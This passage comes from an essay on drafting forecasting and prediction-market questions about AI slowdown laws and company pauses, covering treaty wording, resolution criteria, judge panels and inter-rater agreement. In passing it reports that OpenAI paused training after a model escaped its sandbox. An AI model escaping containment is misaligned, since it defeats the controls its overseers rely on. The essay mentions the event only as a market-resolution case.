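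Treaties add a stage, because a country that signs one usually has to ratify it before becoming party to it. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but have not ratified it, so they would satisfy a question about signing that treaty but not one about being party to it. Metaculus has asked about AI treaties in both ways. As of 26 December 2024, its forecasters gave a 37 percent chance that the two countries would be party to such a treaty by 2040. An undated snapshot of Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* shows 70 percent for a treaty that both had signed. Different forecasters at different times may explain part of the gap, but someone who quoted either number as "the chance of a US–China AI treaty" would leave out whether the question required the countries to sign the treaty or be party to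 it.

A Manifold question on whether an international pause on large training runs will be "in effect" on 1 January 2028 stood at 5 percent on 23 February 2025. Because it covers only that date, it would resolve no even if a pause lasted from January to November 2027. This makes the question useful for planning a training run in 2028 but poorly suited to estimating whether governments will ever pause AI.

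Kalshi's general contract for new laws, by contrast, defines enactment as the completion of all constitutional and legal requirements, so a later effective date shouldn't matter. Its AI terms are worded less carefully. They concern bills that have become law, but under the passage on exports "an introduced bill" of a certain kind would qualify, and members of Congress introduce bills long before anyone votes on them. The rest of the document makes it fairly clear that introduction alone isn't enough, though the passage could be read otherwise.

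A question that asks specifically about entry into force can still leave a gap in its answer options. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US*, which concerns safety requirements for AI models, initially had no answer that covered a law taking effect on 31 December 2030. Its author noticed this and edited the options, remarking that "writing questions is hard".

### The Kalshi question on company pauses

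Kalshi also lets people bet on whether a major AI company will pause for safety reasons before 2027. Under the binding terms, *AIPAUSE*, the market resolves to "Yes" if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has paused development or training of "any model", or any other AI research, for safety reasons. The terms set no minimum length or size, so stopping a small experiment for an afternoon to fix a safety problem would count if the company announced it.

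One trader complained in January 2026 that the question was "so weird" because companies routinely pause development over safety concerns, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*. Someone who read the terms as covering those routine pauses should have put the probability near 100 percent, while someone who took the title to mean a dramatic halt at a leading company would have put it much lower. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* lists a price of 13 percent on 8 June 2026, so most of the money probably came from traders who expected the question to require a dramatic halt.

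Two months later, OpenAI paused frontier training after a model escaped its sandbox. That should be enough for a yes under the market's binding terms, and OpenAI's 11-day pause in September would be enough as well. The main complication is that the binding terms accept both the companies' own releases and New York Times reporting, while the short rules most traders see name only the Times. Longterm Wiki describes the market as effectively a bet on whether the Times will publish a certain kind of article.

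Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next training run is a less obvious case, because a company can't pause a run it hasn't started, though the delay may still count as pausing "development". It's also unclear whether the delay was for safety reasons. Anthropic's prospectus attributed an earlier delay to protecting its models from theft, and a judge would have to decide whether that is a safety reason.

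Other questions would treat the same events differently. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) required a pause of all training runs above a certain size before 2026, and its forecast stood at 2.5 percent on 30 June 2025. Under the criteria in Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause*, a pause of any length counted. If the deadline had been a year later, a judge would have needed to know whether OpenAI had stopped every run above some size or only those it considered risky.

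jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked a narrower question in *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, which covered only pauses before 2025 that followed the detection of dangerous capabilities. It resolved no for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in January 2025. OpenAI's August 2026 pause might have met the capability condition, since escaping a sandbox demonstrates a dangerous ability, but a judge could instead have blamed a badly built sandbox. A Manifold question for 2026 is broader and counts delayed product releases if the company gives safety as its main reason. A company could satisfy it by holding back a finished chatbot while training its next model at full speed.

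None of these questions requires a government to do anything. Someone who read the 13 percent price in June as the chance of a slowdown policy would have misread it, and OpenAI's pauses would not have counted as such a policy. A company pause could make a law less likely if legislators concluded that companies were already being careful enough, or more likely if it convinced them that the danger was real.

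## Writing criteria that two readers would apply alike

A forecast on a loosely worded question combines a guess about what governments will do with a guess about what the judge will count. Suppose people are forecasting whether the United States will "slow down frontier AI" before 2029, and nobody has defined the phrase. A forecaster can group the possible outcomes by the strictest law in force, so that exactly one group applies, and then estimate how likely the judge is to count each group as a slowdown.

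| Strictest law in force | Chance of this outcome | Chance that the judge counts it | Contribution to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on large training runs | 3% | 100% | 3 points |
| Approval before training | 12% | 50% | 6 points |
| Reporting of training runs | 35% | 10% | 3.5 points |
| None of these | 50% | 0% | 0 points |

The probability of a yes is the sum of the contributions:

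0.03 × 1 + 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.125

Only 3 of these 12.5 points concern a moratorium, so if the question resolved yes, the odds would be about three to one that there was no moratorium.

Another forecaster might expect the same of Congress but think the judge more generous, with a 90 percent chance of counting an approval law and a 30 percent chance of counting a reporting law. Her forecast would be 24.3 percent, nearly twice the original. Someone who put the chance of a moratorium at 12.5 percent and expected no other law would match the original forecast while disagreeing with most of the reasoning behind it. Changes in the forecast over time are just as hard to interpret. If the chance of a reporting law rose by 20 points and the chance of no law fell by the same amount, the original forecast would rise to 14.5 percent, and a journalist might report that a slowdown was now more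 likely.

Vague wording also discourages forecasters. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, points out that when a judge is hard to predict, forecasters have to study the judge instead of the subject, which many of them find less interesting. If the platform cancels the question, they get no reward for their work.

### Seven things to settle

Ordinary words cause much of the disagreement over how to apply criteria. Gil describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. As the date approached, the two sides needed an arbiter because it wasn't clear what counted as a restaurant or as selling regularly. One candidate restaurant was a company's test kitchen that at first gave the food away.

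A question about US slowdown policy has to settle at least seven things.

| Field | Loose wording | Tighter wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | "The US" | The federal government, not a state |
| Legal act | "Restrictions" | A statute, regulation or executive order that covers all private developers above the trigger |
| Binding force | "Commits to" | Breaking the rule is unlawful and can lead to a penalty or court order |
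| What it holds back | "AI development" | Training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and not just release |
| What a compliant developer may do | "Limits" | Nothing the developer does can make the run lawful |
| Trigger | "Large runs" | At most ten times the largest known run |
| Date | "By 2029" | The rule applies to developers before 1 January 2029 |

Some of these choices could reasonably be different. For example, requiring that a rule cover all developers excludes orders against a single company, such as the June 2026 directive to Anthropic. Someone who mainly wants to know whether a particular company will have to stop should include them.

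The trigger is the hardest part to write, because training runs keep growing. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), an essay on the website of the forecaster Nuño Sempere, deals with a similar problem by defining a "leading lab" as one that, within the last two years, has done a training run at least a hundredth the size of the largest at the time. A cap's trigger can also be set relative to the largest run. For example, ten times Grok 4's training run is about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which developers would reach in about 17 months if the largest runs grew fivefold a year. The tenfold margin also allows for runs that companies have kept secret.

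A relative trigger needs someone to keep a record of the largest runs. According to the essay, such data may not be available in future, so the question should name a substitute source. Missing data is a common reason for questions to fail. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had a person check 100 questions written by their AI system. Three needed cancelling, all because the data source was unavailable. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped the collection of the figures.

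Even "operation" needs a definition. The essay raises the question of whether multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a total is one operation or two. The figure of 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP in the trillion-parameter example is based on counting two. Counting one would reduce it to about 5.1 × 10^25, well below the American threshold. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy and published on the same website, resolves the ambiguity by counting every addition, subtraction, multiplication or division as one operation.

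Question writers can take some definitions from the open-source dictionary of AI terms that Terraform and Goldhaber introduced for this purpose in *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*. If several questions share a definition of "training run", readers can at least compare the forecasts.

### A strict draft and a broad draft

A strict version of the question, meant to catch only prohibitions that a developer can't lift by complying, might read:

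> This question resolves yes if, before 1 January 2029, a US federal statute, regulation or executive order takes effect that bars all private developers from training runs above a stated amount of compute, and nothing a developer does can make such a run lawful. At some time before that date, the stated amount must be no more than ten times the compute used in the largest run in Epoch AI's database.

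A broad version would add approval regimes:

> This version resolves yes if the strict version does, or if, before the same date, such a measure bars those runs until a federal authority approves them. The same limit on the stated amount applies.

Without the opening words of the broad version, a literal judge could accept an approval law but reject a moratorium, because during a complete halt there may be no authority that can agree to anything. Those words also let readers subtract one forecast from the other. The invented figures give 3 percent for the strict version and 15 percent for the broad one, so the chance of an approval law without a moratorium is the 12-point difference.

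The next table applies the drafts to seven measures, on the assumption that each has become federal law and taken effect.

| Measure | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Report training runs above 10^26 FLOP | No | No |
| Get approval before releasing a model | No | No |
| Get approval before training above 10^26 FLOP | Unclear | Yes |
| No training above 10^25 FLOP until a new department is staffed | Yes | Yes |
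| No training above 10^26 FLOP until the developer's security can keep out foreign spies | Unclear | Unclear |
| Wait 60 days before a new model may help build its successor | No | No |
| No training run above 10^30 FLOP | No | No |

The words "nothing a developer does" make it unclear how the strict version applies to approval before training. One reader could say that a developer makes its run lawful by applying successfully. Another could say that only the authority's decision, which the developer can't control, makes it lawful.

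The security rule is a conditional pause much like Wiblin's. As with Wiblin's, it is unclear whether the rule counts under the strict version, because experts may disagree about whether any company can meet the standard. Under the broad version, the rule counts if an official has to certify that the security is good enough, because the developer then needs the government's agreement, but not if the company judges its own security.

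An extra clause can fix most of this:

Under the strict version, a requirement for case-by-case approval, or a condition that developers must meet themselves, counts only after 12 months in which at least one developer has tried to satisfy it and none has succeeded. Under the broad version, a condition counts immediately if an official must certify that a developer has met it.

Approval before training now counts as a slowdown policy only under the broad version. The security rule does not count under the strict version at first, but it would after a year of failed attempts. The clause would also cover an approval office that never reaches a decision, as happened with genetically modified crops in Europe.

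This criterion would delay the answer. If a law took effect in December 2028, the judge might not be able to resolve the question and score forecasters until December 2029. Judges would also need to know whether any developer had tried to meet the law's conditions, which companies might not disclose. A draft that ignored conditions altogether would be quicker to apply, but the question would then not resolve yes even if a government imposed a test that nobody could pass.

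The clause could also lead a literal judge to exclude a whole cap by mistake. Some proposed caps let officials approve exceptions for medical technology or safety evaluations, and the judge might call this "case-by-case approval". Adding "for general-purpose models" after those words would prevent that.

Neither draft covers the waiting period, although a mandatory wait is probably a weak explicit slowdown. Extending the broad version to any rule about how developers train would cover it, but would also cover copyright rules on training data, so it's better to give waiting periods their own question.

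The cap of 10^30 fails because it is about 2,000 times the largest known run. A cap of 10^28 would fail at first but could qualify later if the largest known run passed 10^27 before the deadline. The strict draft therefore uses the wording "at some time before the deadline" rather than "on the day it takes effect".

### Separate questions and scales

Asking about each kind of measure separately removes much of the need for a general definition. *AI safety forecasting questions* does this in part. It includes general questions about rules to slow AI, but also separate questions on whether the US or EU will require leading labs to report their compute and whether either will require them to cap it.

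The main drawback is the time forecasters would need. Seven kinds of measure, four governments and three deadlines would make 84 questions, most of them about unlikely events. Gil worries that many similar questions spread forecasters' attention too thinly, and *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* adds that they can be dull to work on. The seven measures in the test would be too many for most platforms, but three or four questions seem manageable.

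Readers also can't add the probabilities of different questions to get the chance of at least one yes. Passing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would produce a yes on both a moratorium question and an approval question, because its pause leads into an approval regime. If forecasters gave each question a 10 percent chance of a yes, based only on the chance of that Act passing, the chance of at least one yes would be 10 percent, not 20.

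The essay recommends an approach from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, which combined forecasts on overlapping questions into an index. An index gives readers a single number for a fuzzy idea. For slowdown policies, though, publishing it without the individual forecasts would hide which kind of law had become more likely.

A graded scale has a similar weakness. The list of questions includes one on whether a government's response to AI will be very lax, lax, stringent or very stringent. Two readers could agree on every fact about the EU AI Act and still disagree on whether it is "stringent", since it demands a lot of paperwork but doesn't limit the size of training runs. Defined steps would help:

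- 0: no binding rule on frontier training
- 1: reports only
- 2: safety duties before training
- 3: government consent before training
- 4: a prohibition that compliance can't lift

People should forecast the chance of each step rather than an average, because an average may barely change when an important possibility disappears. With the invented figures, the average is 0.35 × 1 + 0.12 × 3 + 0.03 × 4 = 0.83, slightly below the score of 1 for a reporting duty. If the 3 percent chance of a moratorium, the possibility many readers care about most, is reassigned to no law, the average falls only to 0.71.

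### Panels of judges

No list of criteria can cover every possible law, so someone has to decide the cases it misses. *AI safety forecasting questions* proposes a "resolution council", a panel that would use its judgment where a question has no other source for an answer. One question is whether the United States will pass a regulation "designed to slow A.I. progress", with deadlines from 2028 to 2044. The council would resolve any ambiguities in that question.

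The question about the EU has almost the same wording as the one about the US, but it requires a regulation "openly designed" to slow AI. If legislators hid their purpose, the same law might count in the US but not in the EU. The author may not have meant anything by adding "openly", but a careful forecaster would have to consider it.

A panel works best when forecasters can predict its decisions. Someone forecasting the 2044 question today doesn't know who will be on the council in 2044, let alone whether its members will think an approval regime is designed to slow AI or to make it safe. Published decisions on sample cases would help, as earlier judgments help a lawyer advise a client.

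*Systematizing Epistemics*, a forum essay on how to resolve forecasts, recommends naming the final decision-maker beforehand. In the discussion below the essay, its author suggests that intent should settle ambiguous wording but not override clear wording. This is a sensible rule for a slowdown panel, which could use a statement of intent to decide whether a new kind of permit counts as "approval", but couldn't call a reporting law a moratorium just because the law's sponsors wanted one.

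The rule doesn't settle every case, because people disagree about what is clear. Another commenter recalls a question whose wording seemed completely unambiguous to him and its author, but not to another forecaster.

Having several judges reduces random mistakes. If three judges each had an 80 percent chance of reading a law as the author intended, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 90 percent of the time. But judges who read the same sentence often misread it in the same way.

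Bosse and colleagues provide some evidence that copies of an AI agent share mistakes. Three copies resolved 1,499 questions and gave the same answer on all but 131. But the copies would not have cancelled any questions, while a human checker thought that 3 in a sample of 100 needed cancelling. The agents tended to trust what they found in search results without checking whether the question allowed that source.

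### Measuring agreement before the question opens

The most direct way to find out whether two readers would apply a criterion alike is to have them try it. The author collects some real laws and some invented ones close to the boundary, and several people who didn't help with the draft classify them independently. The author then rewrites the parts of the criterion that caused disagreement. A new round needs different readers and different laws, because the first readers now know what the author meant.

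The share of cases on which readers agree can be flattering. Suppose two readers classify 40 laws and agree on 34, or 85 percent:

| | Reader B: yes | Reader B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: yes | 6 | 2 |
| Reader A: no | 4 | 28 |

Most of the agreement between the two readers is on laws that obviously don't count as slowdown policies. At least one reader counted 12 of the laws, but both counted only six of those.

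Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. Reader A says yes to 20 percent of the laws and Reader B to 25 percent. If they had handed out those answers at random, they would have agreed on

0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.65

or 65 percent of the laws. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the readers actually covered:

(0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

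A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. There's no natural pass mark, but 0.57 would be poor for a question people were going to bet money on.

Nobody seems to have published a trial of this kind for AI slowdown laws. The AI agents' 91 percent unanimity probably overstates how often readers would agree on such laws, because Bosse and colleagues had already filtered out questions that looked ambiguous. Legal training may not solve the problem. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* notes that experts in law and several other fields often reach different judgments on identical cases.

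A trial takes fairly little work compared with a disputed market. Bosse and colleagues report that people took an average of 13 minutes to resolve each question carefully. At that speed, five readers could classify 40 laws in about 43 hours in total. Long bills would take longer to read, so whoever writes the criteria could give the readers accurate summaries, though this would not test how they interpret a real statute's wording.

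Forecasting platforms can also pay people to find flaws in their criteria. Gil reports that Polymarket offered bounties of hundreds of dollars for finding them, and that Augur let traders bet that a question would turn out to be invalid. A high price on that bet was a sign to everyone else that the wording might be flawed.

### Easy to apply, or close to what people care about

A criterion can produce high agreement and still not be useful. Two readers would almost always agree on whether a statute contains the phrase "training run", but that test would count reporting laws as slowdown policies and miss a ban on new data centres.

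Gil calls a question "misaligned" when its wording is clear but differs from what the person asking cares about. In his example, traders bet on whether North Korea would launch a missile beyond its own airspace by a certain date. North Korea did, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. The department declined to give it, so the contract resolved "no". The rule was easy to apply, but traders who had correctly predicted the launch lost money.

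*Systematizing Epistemics* explains why this conflict recurs. Forecasters usually want clear rules, while people who use the forecasts want answers that fit the question's purpose. The essay compares a speed limit, which a camera can enforce, with a ban on unsafe driving, which is closer to what the public wants but depends much more on a police officer's judgment.

Most people who ask about a moratorium care about the delay it causes, which no judge can observe directly. *AI safety forecasting questions* includes a question about a similar effect, asking how far a US compute cap would set the country back against China. It compares the size of the two countries' largest training runs with and without the cap. The list suggests that this is more meaningful as an estimation exercise than as a forecasting question.

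*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the same tension as a trade-off between rigour and relevance, and recommends a mixture of questions with different strengths. The strict and broad drafts could provide the rigour. For relevance, forecasters could separately estimate how many months each kind of law would delay a stated capability.

Nobody could score those estimates against what happened, but Karger and colleagues propose a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The teams get feedback within days. If collusion and lazy guessing are impractical, their best strategy should be to work out the most reasonable answer. Agreement would still not show that the teams were right, because both could underestimate how quickly developers catch up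 after a pause and score very well with estimates that were off by a year.
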